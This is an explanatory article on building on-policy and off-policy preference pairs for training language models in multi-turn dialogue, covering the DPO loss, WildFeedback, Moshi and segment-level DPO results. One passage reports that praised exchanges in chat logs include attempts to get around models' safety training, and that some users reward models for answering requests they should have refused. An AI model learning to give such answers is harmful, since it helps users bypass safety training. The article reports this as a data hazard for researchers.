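# Off-policy and on-policy preference data for training language models in multi-turn dialogue

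## Preference pairs in a conversation, and what makes them on-policy

A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). It writes a reply by repeatedly drawing tokens from those probabilities. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, then turn it into a conversational assistant through post-training. Post-training relies heavily on preference data, in which a person or a second model has compared two responses to the same conversation and marked one as better.

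Conversations often run over several turns, and the recorded replies come from a particular model at a particular date. The model now in training may not have written the earlier replies, and it may not write anything like the two responses under comparison. Researchers call data on-policy when the model in training produced them, and off-policy when they came from a person, another model, or an older version of the same model. Off-policy data are more plentiful and cheaper than on-policy conversations, so developers have good reason to ask how much they lose by reusing old conversations.

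### Cutting a pair out of a conversation

Suppose a user asks an assistant for a letter cancelling a gym membership, and the assistant writes a full page. The user asks for a shorter letter and adds that the contract runs until March. The assistant replies with a four-line letter that mentions March. In a third message, the user asks whether the gym can charge for the remaining months.

To make a preference pair at this point, a developer needs two possible answers to the user's third message. Suppose one answer says flatly that the gym can charge, and the other says that it depends on the notice clause and asks the user to paste it in. If a judge prefers the second answer, it becomes the chosen response and the first becomes the rejected response. The history is the five messages up to and including the user's last question.

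The same log also yields pairs at earlier points in the conversation. After the second user message, the history holds three messages, and the pair consists of two short letters. After the first user message, the history is only the opening request. Many developers ignore these earlier points. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual shortcut, which treats everything before the final reply as one long prompt and trains the model on that reply alone.

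### From a preference to a loss

Let $x_h$ be the user's message at turn $h$, $y_h$ the assistant's reply, and $s_h = (x_1, y_1, \dots, x_{h-1}, y_{h-1}, x_h)$ the history at that turn. In reinforcement learning (RL), the study of learning from rewards, a language model is a policy, meaning a rule $\pi_\theta(y \mid s)$ that assigns a probability to each possible response $y$ given the history $s$. Here $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A response's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the history and the tokens before it. This product is tiny for long responses, so the formulas below use logarithms.

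*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard way to improve a policy using preferences. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to reproduce good example responses. The SFT model then produces two answers to each prompt, and people mark the better one. The developer uses these comparisons to fit a reward model, a network that gives any response a score $r(s, y)$ as a stand-in for human judgement. Finally, RL trains the policy to earn high scores, with a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it was trained on, and because without it the policy tends to produce only a few high-scoring answers.

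Fitting the reward model requires some assumption about how scores turn into choices. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model:

$$p(y^+ \succ y^- \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,y^+)}}{e^{r(s,y^+)} + e^{r(s,y^-)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,y^+) - r(s,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The left side is the probability that a judge prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$. It is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when $y^+$ scores one point higher, and 95% when it scores three points higher. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding ten points to every response at one history would not change any prediction. Comparisons made at a single history therefore carry no information about whether the conversation should have reached that history.

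Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the goal of the RL step without a separate reward model. The RL step maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s)}\big[r(s,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average, $D$ is the dataset, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The best policy for this objective has a known form: $\pi^*(y \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{r(s,y)/\beta} / Z(s)$. Solving for the reward gives

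$$r(s,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

The term $Z(s)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write, and nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends on the history alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one reward from the other. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and asking for the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable yields the DPO loss:

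$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,\,y^+,\,y^-) \sim D}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid s)}\right)\right]$$

Here $y^+$ is the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one. Each fraction is a response's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. At the start of training the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.693. If training makes the chosen response twice as likely and the rejected one half as likely, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the loss falls to about 0.626. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model; Gao and colleagues used values from 0.03 to 0.3 in their DPO runs. Each training step raises the probability of the chosen response relative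 to that of the rejected one, and the update is larger for pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order.

In the RL objective, $y$ comes from $\pi_\theta$, the policy in training, whereas both responses in the DPO loss come from $D$ and can have been written by anyone or any model. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, count this as an advantage because DPO can learn from another model's output. Rafailov and colleagues were more careful. They sample the pairs from the reference model, and for public datasets whose original SFT model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a reference model on the chosen responses to bring it closer to the unknown source.

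### A dialogue as states and actions

In a conversation, the same concern extends to the history. Gao and colleagues describe dialogue as a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of a sequence of decisions. The state at turn $h$ is the history $s_h$, and the action is the reply $y_h$. The user then sends a message $x_{h+1}$, drawn from a distribution $T(\cdot \mid s_h, y_h)$, and the next state is the history with the reply and this message added. The model does not control how the user responds, and the same reply may bring thanks from one person and a complaint from another. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same set-up but lets $x$ include other incoming information as well as the user's words.

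For the gym conversation, the probability of the whole exchange is

$$\rho(x_1)\;\pi(y_1 \mid s_1)\;T(x_2 \mid s_1, y_1)\;\pi(y_2 \mid s_2)\;T(x_3 \mid s_2, y_2)\;\pi(y_3 \mid s_3)$$

with $\rho$ for the distribution of opening messages. A different policy changes every $\pi$ in this product. The user's habits, $T$, stay the same, but they now apply to different replies. Only the opening message is independent of the assistant. A model that began by asking when the contract ends would have drawn a different second message from the same user, and the question about remaining months might have come earlier or never. So each policy has its own distribution of histories, and the distance between the histories of two policies can grow with every turn.

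Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, define states more finely, treating each token as an action and the text before it as the state. This suits a single long answer. The turn-level description is coarser, but it shows where the user's messages enter.

### Which parts can be off-policy

The history is off-policy if an older model wrote the earlier assistant replies (the page-long letter and the four-line version), no matter how the developer obtains the responses to the third message.

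User messages are less straightforward, because no assistant policy produces them. They belong to the current policy's conversations only in the sense that they answer replies the current policy wrote. In a logged conversation, each user message answers the reply before it, but in an experiment it may not. In one of their two settings, Gao and colleagues took users' questions from existing datasets in their original order and had the model write its own reply to each, so the questions did not depend on the new replies. In that setting, the gym customer would ask for a shorter letter even if the first letter had only four lines.

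The two candidate responses can also come from different sources. *TurnWise* (2026) built multi-turn pairs for Olmo 3 7B, an open model, using only responses from other models. In one set, GPT-4.1 wrote the chosen responses and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the rejected ones. A second set paired responses from a large Qwen 3 model with responses from a very small one. Lambert reports in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that some of the responses used to train Tülu 3, an earlier open model, came from the model being trained and the rest from a larger pool, so a single pair could contain one of each.

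*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines training as on-policy if the current policy produced both responses to the prompt, and off-policy otherwise. This is enough for single questions. In dialogue, however, the prompt includes earlier replies, and the definition does not restrict who wrote them. Two new responses from the current policy to the third message of a two-year-old conversation would count as on-policy. Descriptions of multi-turn data therefore need to specify separately whether the history is on-policy and whether the responses are.

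### Online data, and data that go stale

Many authors use "on-policy" and "online" almost interchangeably, but Zhao and colleagues distinguish them. They use "on-policy" to describe who generated the data, and "online" to describe whether training keeps collecting new data as the model changes or works from a fixed dataset. Guo and colleagues include fresh responses in their definition of online learning, so for them the two terms nearly coincide, though they allow that online training on a mixture of old and new data would be off-policy. Training can be online but off-policy, as when a company gathers new human comparisons every week between the answers of two rival models and trains its own model on them as they arrive. It can also be offline but start on-policy. If a developer samples pairs from the SFT model and then trains it on that fixed file, the responses are on-policy only at the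 first update.

A fixed preference dataset becomes less on-policy during training because the policy changes and the data do not. Guo and colleagues distinguish an initial shift, which occurs when another model wrote the responses, from a gradual shift, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. Fine-tuning on the dataset first can reduce the initial shift, but removing the gradual shift requires new samples. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, analyse the simplest procedure for collecting them: draw a batch of prompts, sample two responses to each from the current policy, obtain the preferences, minimise the DPO loss on that batch, and repeat with the updated policy. They note in a footnote that this is, strictly speaking, only partly online because the data arrive in batches.

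Lanchantin and colleagues tested how old samples can be before their age affects results. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they varied the number of updates between refreshes of the model that generates the responses. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday instructions, the win rate was 53.2% with no refresh, 81.6% with a refresh every ten updates and 83.1% with a refresh at every update. In mathematics, refreshing every 100 updates worked about as well as refreshing more often. These results suggest that most of the drop in performance comes from never refreshing the model, though all the tasks were single-turn.

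Large asynchronous systems generate responses and train the model at the same time, so a sample may be out of date when the model learns from it. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) measures this age as policy lag, the number of versions between the model that wrote a token and the model that learns from it. Samples age both while the model is writing them and while they wait in a queue. Admitting older samples slowed the early phase of training, most clearly when samples could be up to eight versions old. *DORA* (2026) found a pass rate of 55.6% for samples one version old, against 58.9% for current samples, but the gap disappeared among problems of equal difficulty. Hard problems produce longer responses, which more often finish after an update. *Li²SAO* (2026) accordingly counts a lag of one version as on-policy, and in practice the term covers samples from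 any version recent enough that the difference is negligible. Staleness affects multi-turn conversations more than single answers, since the model may be updated several times between the first reply and the last.

### Four ways to build the data

The choices about history, responses and turn combine into four main designs, and Gao and colleagues compared all four. The last column of the table shows how many messages one pair requires in a five-turn conversation. The opening message always comes from the dataset.

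| Design | History | Candidate responses | What must be sampled | New messages for one pair, five turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All logged | Logged | Logged, last turn | Nothing | None |
| Logged history, fresh responses | Logged | Current policy, last turn | Two responses | 2 assistant |
| Fresh history, last turn only | Current policy and a user | Current policy, last turn | A full conversation and a second final reply | 6 assistant, 4 user |
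| Fresh history, any turn | Current policy and a user | Current policy, any turn, each played out to the end | A full conversation and a second ending from the chosen turn | 8 assistant, 6 user on average |

When everything is already logged, the developer has little to do beyond the training itself. Lambert points out that the developer can even compute the reference model's probabilities once in advance and store them, which halves peak memory. This design can also use whatever the log contains. Gao and colleagues had 205,000 training examples for it, compared with about 64,000 for each of the other designs.

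Fresh responses to a logged history are quick to sample, since no user has to answer them. Judging them takes more work, because the labels in the log do not apply to new text. People are too slow and costly to judge every new batch, so Guo and colleagues used a large language model as the judge. The model agreed with human raters about 70% of the time.

A fresh history requires someone to play the user. Gao and colleagues used a user simulator, a second language model that writes the next question. It had 70 billion parameters, while the model in training had 8 billion. The messages must also be written one after another, because neither side can write before the other has finished. But the developer can set the length of the conversations. Of the logged histories that Gao and colleagues used with fresh responses, 54% had a single turn and only 3% had five, whereas their simulated conversations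 were spread evenly from one turn to five. Differences in results between these designs may therefore partly reflect conversation length.

In the last design, a preference between two replies reflects what each reply leads to, which comparing the replies in isolation cannot capture. At the second user message in the gym conversation, for example, the assistant shortens the letter at once in one branch and first asks what the contract says about notice in the other. Both branches run to the end, the reward model scores each complete conversation, and the reply from the higher-scoring branch becomes the chosen response for that turn. Gao and colleagues show that the difference between the two final scores equals, on average, the difference in expected outcome between the two replies. A single pair of branches is still noisy, because the simulated user may happen to ask an easier question in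 one of them. Their method, REFUEL, trains on the size of the score difference, whereas DPO would use only its sign.

Playing out two endings of a conversation requires starting from the same point twice. This is easy with a language model, because the developer only has to feed it the partial conversation again. A human user who has already seen one reply cannot react to another as if it were the first. Some developers therefore compromise by starting from an arbitrary turn in a logged conversation and generating two new continuations with a simulated user, an approach Gao and colleagues also tested.

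Fresh data also have to be regenerated as the policy changes. REFUEL generated its entire dataset at the start of each of two rounds. One pass through 64,000 examples in batches of 128 takes about 500 updates, so the final batches of a round come from a policy about 500 updates older than the one being trained.

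## How preference pairs are built from logged conversations

A conversation log normally holds one reply to each user message, but a preference pair needs two. To build a pair from a log, developers must find or create a second reply and then decide which is better. Their methods differ mainly in which person or model writes the second reply and which one judges the pair.

### Two logged replies to the same history

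Some logs already contain both responses needed for a preference pair. Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, which Bai and colleagues released in 2022, came from crowdworkers chatting with language models. At each turn the worker saw two replies and continued the conversation from the one they picked. In the helpfulness part, workers picked the better reply. In the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke the model and picked the more harmful reply, which serves as the rejected response. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) counts 118,263 conversations in this dataset, with responses averaging only 95 tokens.

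On Chatbot Arena, a public website, each user sees answers from two anonymous models and ranks them (Liu, Zhang and Choi, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, 2025). *Playpen* (2025) gets its pairs from dialogue games, which models can play many times from the same start. The method pairs replies from successful games with different replies that other runs gave at exactly the same point, which yields about 86,000 pairs.

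A direct comparison of two replies is the cleanest label available in a log, because the judge saw both in context. For any later model, though, the conversation history and both replies are off-policy. Most chat logs also have no second reply to compare.

### Turning a complaint into a pair

Ordinary logs record how users reacted. If someone objects to a reply, a developer can treat that reply as the rejected response and have a model write a better one. Shi and colleagues did this with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations that users shared in exchange for free access.

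Shi and colleagues began with 148,715 multi-turn conversations. GPT-4 checked each user message for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks or praise, and nine signs of dissatisfaction, such as asking for a revision or pointing out a factual error. It found satisfaction in 5,447 conversations and dissatisfaction in 13,582. Shi and colleagues report that 12.8% of the conversations contain feedback. This matches the sum of the two counts divided by the total, so they may have counted conversations with both kinds twice.

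GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted in a sentence or two. The history for each pair is the conversation up to the reply the user reacted to. Shi and colleagues built two versions of the dataset, one with responses from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and one with responses from the model being trained.

Suppose ChatGPT was the assistant in the gym conversation. It answered the third message by saying flatly that the gym can charge for the remaining months, and the user objected that this must depend on the notice clause. GPT-4 might summarise the preference as "the user wants an answer that takes the notice clause into account". The two versions of the pair would then look like this, with Llama 3 as the model in training:

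| | GPT-4 version | On-policy version |
|---|---|---|
| History | Five messages, including ChatGPT's two letters | The same five messages |
| Rejected response | ChatGPT's flat answer, from the log | Llama 3's answer to the history alone |
| Chosen response | GPT-4's answer, with the summarised preference in its system prompt | Llama 3's answer, with the same preference in its system prompt |
| Filter | None | GPT-4 must find that the chosen response fits the preference better |
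| Pairs in the dataset | 20,281 | 10,659 |

A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the conversation. Here it lets the model's answer address the complaint in advance.

In the on-policy version, the user never saw either response, so their objection may not apply. If Llama 3 asks about the notice clause without being prompted to, for example, the pair may be of little use for training. The filter is partly meant to remove such pairs. Over 70% of GPT-4's chosen responses fitted the users' preferences better than the rejected ones, compared with about half for the smaller models. Shi and colleagues therefore kept every GPT-4 pair but removed on-policy pairs in which the chosen response was not the better fit. This left 9,194 pairs for Phi 3, 10,659 for Llama 3 and 11,509 for Qwen 2.

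The chosen response in the on-policy version is also only partly on-policy. Llama 3 wrote it, but with an instruction that is missing from the history used as the training prompt. If $c$ is the summarised preference, the chosen response is sampled from $\pi(y \mid s, c)$ and the rejected response from $\pi(y \mid s)$. A response that is likely given $c$ may be quite unlikely without it.

### What the two versions did for the trained models

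Shi and colleagues trained each model with one pass of SFT on the chosen responses, then one pass of DPO on the pairs. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard scores are win rates in per cent, and the AlpacaEval 2 rates are adjusted for response length. MT-Bench scores are out of ten.

| Model | Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 3 | None | 24.3 | 15.4 | 7.32 |
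| | On-policy pairs | 29.0 | 30.1 | 7.42 |
| | GPT-4 pairs | 34.9 | 32.4 | 7.75 |
| Llama 3 | None | 22.9 | 20.6 | 7.10 |
| | On-policy pairs | 30.1 | 22.1 | 7.15 |
| | GPT-4 pairs | 34.2 | 32.9 | 7.57 |
| Qwen 2 | None | 28.7 | 24.9 | 7.55 |
| | On-policy pairs | 42.6 | 36.1 | 8.02 |
| | GPT-4 pairs | 39.4 | 27.9 | 7.60 |

The GPT-4 pairs and the on-policy pairs both improved all three models. On every benchmark, the GPT-4 pairs did better for Phi 3 and Llama 3, and the on-policy pairs did better for Qwen 2.

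The first two results don't show that off-policy responses are better in general, because GPT-4 is a much stronger writer than any of the three models, which have about 4 to 8 billion parameters, and the SFT pass trained them to copy its answers. The GPT-4 dataset was also roughly twice as large. Qwen 2 had the largest on-policy set of the three, which is consistent with its better result, but three models are too few to establish a pattern. Shi and colleagues found that on-policy data generally needs a lower learning rate, but they list the same rates for all their final runs.

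AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard consist mostly of single questions, and MT-Bench conversations have only two turns, so none of them measures how a model behaves late in a long conversation. GPT-4 models judged the responses in all three tests, and such judges tend to favour text like their own. Both versions used ChatGPT's earlier replies as history, so the experiment cannot show how those replies affected training.

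In the same experiments, Shi and colleagues also made a GPT-4 version and an on-policy version of UltraFeedback, a standard collection of prompts with no user reactions. On AlpacaEval 2, all three models scored higher when trained on the GPT-4 version, including Qwen 2 (40.6% against 38.3%). So the advantage Qwen 2 got from training on its own responses depended on the dataset as well as the model. In five of the six comparisons on that benchmark, models trained on the pairs from user complaints scored one to four points higher than those trained on the corresponding UltraFeedback pairs. The exception was Qwen 2 with GPT-4 responses.

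Shi and colleagues also tested the models on 540 held-out cases from WildChat. Llama 3 trained on the GPT-4 pairs won 45.5% of comparisons against the version trained on UltraFeedback and lost 38.8%. When the judge was also given a summary of the users' preferences, the win rate rose to 50.8%.

### Letting the model in training write both responses

WildFeedback requires a user reaction for every pair, but *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works without one. The method keeps only the conversation history and samples 64 responses from the current policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A reward model then scores them using a persona, a short description of the user drawn from their past conversations. The highest-scoring response becomes the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. Sampling continues as the model trains.

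This raised the model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 20.9% to 77.9%. The same procedure without personas reached 77.0%, so nearly all of the gain came from fresh samples and the reward model. Personas mattered more on a test built from real WildChat users, where a judge model estimated which response each user would prefer. On that test, the win rate against ChatGPT's original replies was 51.3% with personas and 47.9% without them.

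Jin and colleagues' other method does use complaints. They first replaced ChatGPT's replies in the log with replies from Llama, keeping the users' messages. Where a user had objected to a reply, they asked Llama to revise its version to address the objection, then paired the revision with Llama's original. Llama generated both responses and the earlier assistant turns, but the users' messages were still reactions to ChatGPT's replies.

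Jin and colleagues tested whether the complaints themselves helped by having Llama write new replies without seeing the complaints. On the test with real users, training on revisions that used the complaints gave a win rate of 52.0%, against 46.3% for the control. On AlpacaEval 2, the difference was only half a point. The complaints seem to help mainly with what users of that kind want, and much less with general questions. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that also learns from follow-up messages in WildChat, but uses self-distillation instead of preference pairs.

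### Noise and bias in user feedback

Estimates of how often users give feedback vary widely. Jin and colleagues classified 26.5% of user messages in WildChat-1M as renewed attempts with feedback, rising to 83% after the fifth turn. Liu and colleagues hand-labelled just over a hundred conversations, 34 of them from WildChat. In those 34, they found feedback in 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth turn on. They counted rephrased requests and requests for clarification as negative feedback, which partly explains the high figure. Users who keep refining a request may be unhappy with the answers, or may just be working towards what they want.

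Labels are unreliable even with a fixed definition. Shi and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human annotators on 50 conversations using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.69 for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, at 0.70 and 0.54, so a better labelling model could not remove much of the disagreement.

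GPT-4 found only 48% of the dissatisfied messages, which mostly reduces the amount of data. Of the messages it labelled as dissatisfied, 17% were not, and each of these errors can turn an acceptable reply into a rejected response. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, did worse. With the best prompt that Liu and colleagues tried, it found 36% of the feedback in fully annotated conversations, and 39% of what it flagged was wrong.

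Unhappy users are also over-represented. GPT-4 flagged 27,711 dissatisfied messages and 8,186 satisfied ones in WildChat, a ratio of 3.4 to 1. Adjusting both counts for GPT-4's error rates raises the ratio to nearly 6 to 1, though those rates come from a small sample. People who got what they needed often leave without comment, and so do some who gave up. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting pairs may reflect a minority of users.

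A developer who rewarded every praised reply would reward some that the model should have refused to give. Liu and colleagues found that prompts leading to positive feedback were slightly more toxic than average, because some users congratulate a model for answering a request it should have refused. In the Chatbot Arena log, many of the praised exchanges were attempts to get around the model's safety training. Learning from complaints can also be harmful, as when a user objects that the answers are filtered. Shi and colleagues added an instruction to be safe when generating chosen responses and used a moderation tool to remove some conversations, but they do not consider these measures foolproof.

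Other requests are harmless but apply to one person. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. A model that learned from this to make every pasta recipe vegan would have learned the wrong thing. A judge model rated only 47.9% of the feedback in the paper's sample as relevant to everyone asking the same question. The gym customer's remark that the contract runs until March also applies only to that customer, since the assistant could not have known it when writing the first letter.

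Researchers still disagree about whether the content of users' complaints improves training. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite replies that users had disliked, once with the complaint and once from the original request alone, and fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on the results. Using the complaint raised scores in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench but lowered them in all four on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed requests. In one case, the WildBench score fell from 51.7 to 31.8. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unspoken wishes may make a model follow precise instructions less faithfully.

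Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that such evaluations undervalue feedback. They planted errors in good answers and asked two models to revise them with and without simulated feedback. Feedback raised the share of errors fixed from 86.3% to 95.6% for the larger model and from 42.7% to 77.9% for the smaller one. On 1,000 cases of real feedback, the larger model's rate rose from 70% to 89% and the smaller model's from 26% to 53%.

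A strong judge model then compared the two revisions in cases where only the revision with feedback had fixed the fault. With real feedback, the judge preferred the corrected answer in only 34% of cases for the larger model and 54% for the smaller one, and some of the remaining verdicts were ties. The ground truth for these cases is weak, because the automatic check for whether a fault had been fixed agreed poorly with human annotators (a kappa of 0.24). For planted errors, where the check agreed well with annotators (0.81), the judge chose correctly in 54.6% of cases for the larger model and 80.9% for the smaller one. The planted errors alone are therefore good evidence of a blind spot for the larger model's revisions.

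If developers filter pairs with a judge that is given only the request, it may discard a correction the user wanted or mark it as the worse response. Shi and colleagues found the same problem. When GPT-4 was not given the summarised preferences, it often rated the response written without them higher. Liu and colleagues' reward model scored the rewrite that used the complaint higher in 48% of comparisons when the complaint was included in its input, and in 19% when it was not.

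Dropping the quality filter is not a good alternative, because without it the gains from Jin and colleagues' revisions fell from 23.4 to 2.5 points on the test with real users and from 17.7 to 3.3 points on standard benchmarks. Their filter took the user's persona into account when scoring revisions, but it also selected for general quality, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the users and how much from the reward model.

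### Pairs from spoken conversations

A developer can have a judge model read every reply instead of waiting for users to complain. Wu, Mazaré and colleagues (2025) did this in *Aligning Spoken Dialogue Models from User Interactions* for Moshi, an open speech model that listens and talks at the same time. They let the public talk to Moshi freely, transcribed the conversations with the timing of each word, and discarded the users' audio for privacy. Mistral Large 2, a text model, then scored Moshi's replies for qualities such as accuracy, safety and helpfulness.

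In spoken dialogue, a reply can be wrong in its timing as well as its content. When Moshi had interrupted someone, the chosen response was a reply delayed until the person had finished. When Moshi had stayed silent or the content of its reply was at fault, Mistral wrote the chosen response. Wu and colleagues turned the new replies into speech in Moshi's voice and recreated the users' turns in a synthetic voice. The rejected responses were therefore Moshi's own, but Mistral had written many of the chosen ones.

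The dataset contains 154,301 pairs with distinct histories. Timing alone was the problem in 57% of them, content alone in 20%, and both in 23%. Adding more pairs from the same conversations brought the total to 283,740 but did not improve results, which suggests that pairs with overlapping histories add less than one would expect from their number.

The results for Moshi depended on what the preference pairs corrected. Pairs that corrected only content raised its average accuracy on spoken questions from 36.1% to 36.7%, but lowered its safety score from 70.9% to 67.7%. Pairs that corrected the model for staying silent raised accuracy to 39.4%, but the model then talked more than four times as long before pausing. Wu and colleagues chose a mix of 93,490 pairs with fewer examples of silence. With this mix, accuracy was 39.2%, safety was 77.8%, and the model talked about two and a half times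 as long before pausing as it had originally.

Wu and colleagues also trained a version of Moshi with a different voice on the same pairs, which made the rejected responses off-policy as well. Accuracy rose by one point and safety by 11, but talking time increased almost fivefold. The synthetic audio in the histories was in the first model's voice, and they suspect that this mismatch contributed. Kyutai's later model, *moshika rl seamless*, instead uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for skills such as handling pauses and interruptions.

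Human raters scored the trained Moshi higher on coherence, engagement and relevance in conversations of about 30 seconds. In longer conversations they still found it more engaging, but the other results were mixed. The pairs mostly corrected the first bad reply in a conversation, so the model had less training on the later parts of conversations.

### Pairing segments and whole conversations

Some failures involve several replies, as when each message in a negotiation is reasonable but the overall approach fails. One remedy is to pair a successful conversation with an unsuccessful one. *Playpen* includes about 10,000 such pairs, with both conversations in a pair starting from the same game position.

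Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDPO* that whole conversations make coarse preference pairs. Training lowers the relative probability of every reply in the failed conversation, including the good ones. The successful conversation may also have gone better only because the other party was more cooperative. Their alternative, segment-level DPO, compares short stretches of two conversations. They tested it in SOTOPIA, a simulated environment where two agents have private goals, such as persuading a friend to go camping.

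The logs come from the agent's conversations with itself and with GPT-4o. When the agent scores below 7 out of 10 on its goal, GPT-4o identifies the reply where the conversation went wrong. The agent replays the conversation five times from just before that reply, and the method keeps the best replay if it scores higher than the original. GPT-4o then selects the turns in the replay responsible for the higher score, and the method pairs them with the same number of turns from the failed conversation.

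If the segments start at turn $e$ and contain $k$ of the agent's replies each, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \sum_{t=e}^{e+k-1}\left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^+ \mid s_t^+)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^+ \mid s_t^+)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t^- \mid s_t^-)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t^- \mid s_t^-)}\right)\right)\right]$$

With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary DPO loss. For longer segments, the two histories are the same at turn $e$ and differ afterwards, because each includes the agent's earlier replies from its own segment and the partner's reactions to them. The partner's messages appear in the histories, but the loss does not train the agent to produce them.

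The two segments have equal length so that the normalizing term $Z$ cancels out of the objective. In ordinary DPO, $Z(s)$ cancels because both responses share a history, but the histories differ once the conversations diverge. Kong and colleagues restate the objective in terms of how often a policy reaches each combination of history and reply, which makes $Z$ a constant. Each turn then adds one $\beta \log Z$ term, and these terms cancel only if both segments have the same number of turns. When the rejected segment had three turns and the chosen one had one, training collapsed and the agent could no longer hold a conversation.

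The table gives the average goal scores for an agent built on Llama-3.1-8B. All the agents first learned by imitating conversations by GPT-4-turbo.

| What the preference loss compares | Talking to itself | Talking to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (imitation only) | 7.81 | 7.53 |
| One reply (DPO) | 7.95 | 7.80 |
| Whole conversations (ETO, an earlier method) | 8.29 | 8.02 |
| Segments of three replies | 8.40 | 8.10 |
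| Segments chosen by GPT-4o | 8.56 | 8.13 |

Comparing more than one reply clearly helped. Using segments instead of whole conversations helped less, especially with GPT-4o as the partner, and each score comes from a single test run. GPT-4o also located the errors, selected the segments and graded the final conversations.

Another test used GPT-4-turbo instead of the agent to write the chosen side of the pairs. GPT-4-turbo's conversations scored higher than the agent's own, but the agent did worse when trained on them, scoring 8.11 against 8.42 when talking to itself and 7.90 against 7.96 with GPT-4o. Kong and colleagues suggest this may be because the agent gave GPT-4-turbo's segments much lower probabilities than the rejected ones during training. In the WildFeedback experiments, by contrast, Phi 3 and Llama 3 gained more from GPT-4's responses. Kong and colleagues' agent had already learned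 from GPT-4-turbo by imitation, so it may have had less left to learn from it.

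## When the compared responses come from another model

Kong and colleagues' agent did worse when GPT-4-turbo wrote the chosen responses in its preference pairs, while Phi 3 and Llama 3 gained more from GPT-4's answers than from their own. The way the DPO loss treats responses that the model in training would rarely write helps explain how both results are possible. Here, the dialogue history stays fixed and only the two responses change.

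### What one pair changes

Take a single pair at history $s$, and let $u$ be the quantity inside the sigmoid of the DPO loss. The loss for this pair is $-\log \sigma(u)$, and its derivative with respect to $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$. The reference model never changes, so only $\pi_\theta$ contributes to the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\, \sigma(-u)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid s) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid s)\big]$$

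The formula contains only the chosen and rejected responses. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the chosen response's probability up and the rejected one's down. The factor $\sigma(-u)$ starts at one half and shrinks as the model learns to separate the pair.

Suppose the model has only four possible responses and a separate adjustable score, called a logit, for each. The probability of response $k$ is $\pi_k = e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, and the derivative of $\log \pi_y$ with respect to $z_k$ is $1 - \pi_k$ if $k = y$ and $-\pi_k$ otherwise. The $\pi_k$ terms cancel when the rejected response's derivative is subtracted from the chosen response's. One step therefore raises the chosen logit, lowers the rejected logit by the same amount, and leaves the other two unchanged. The probabilities of those two responses change only because all four must sum to one.

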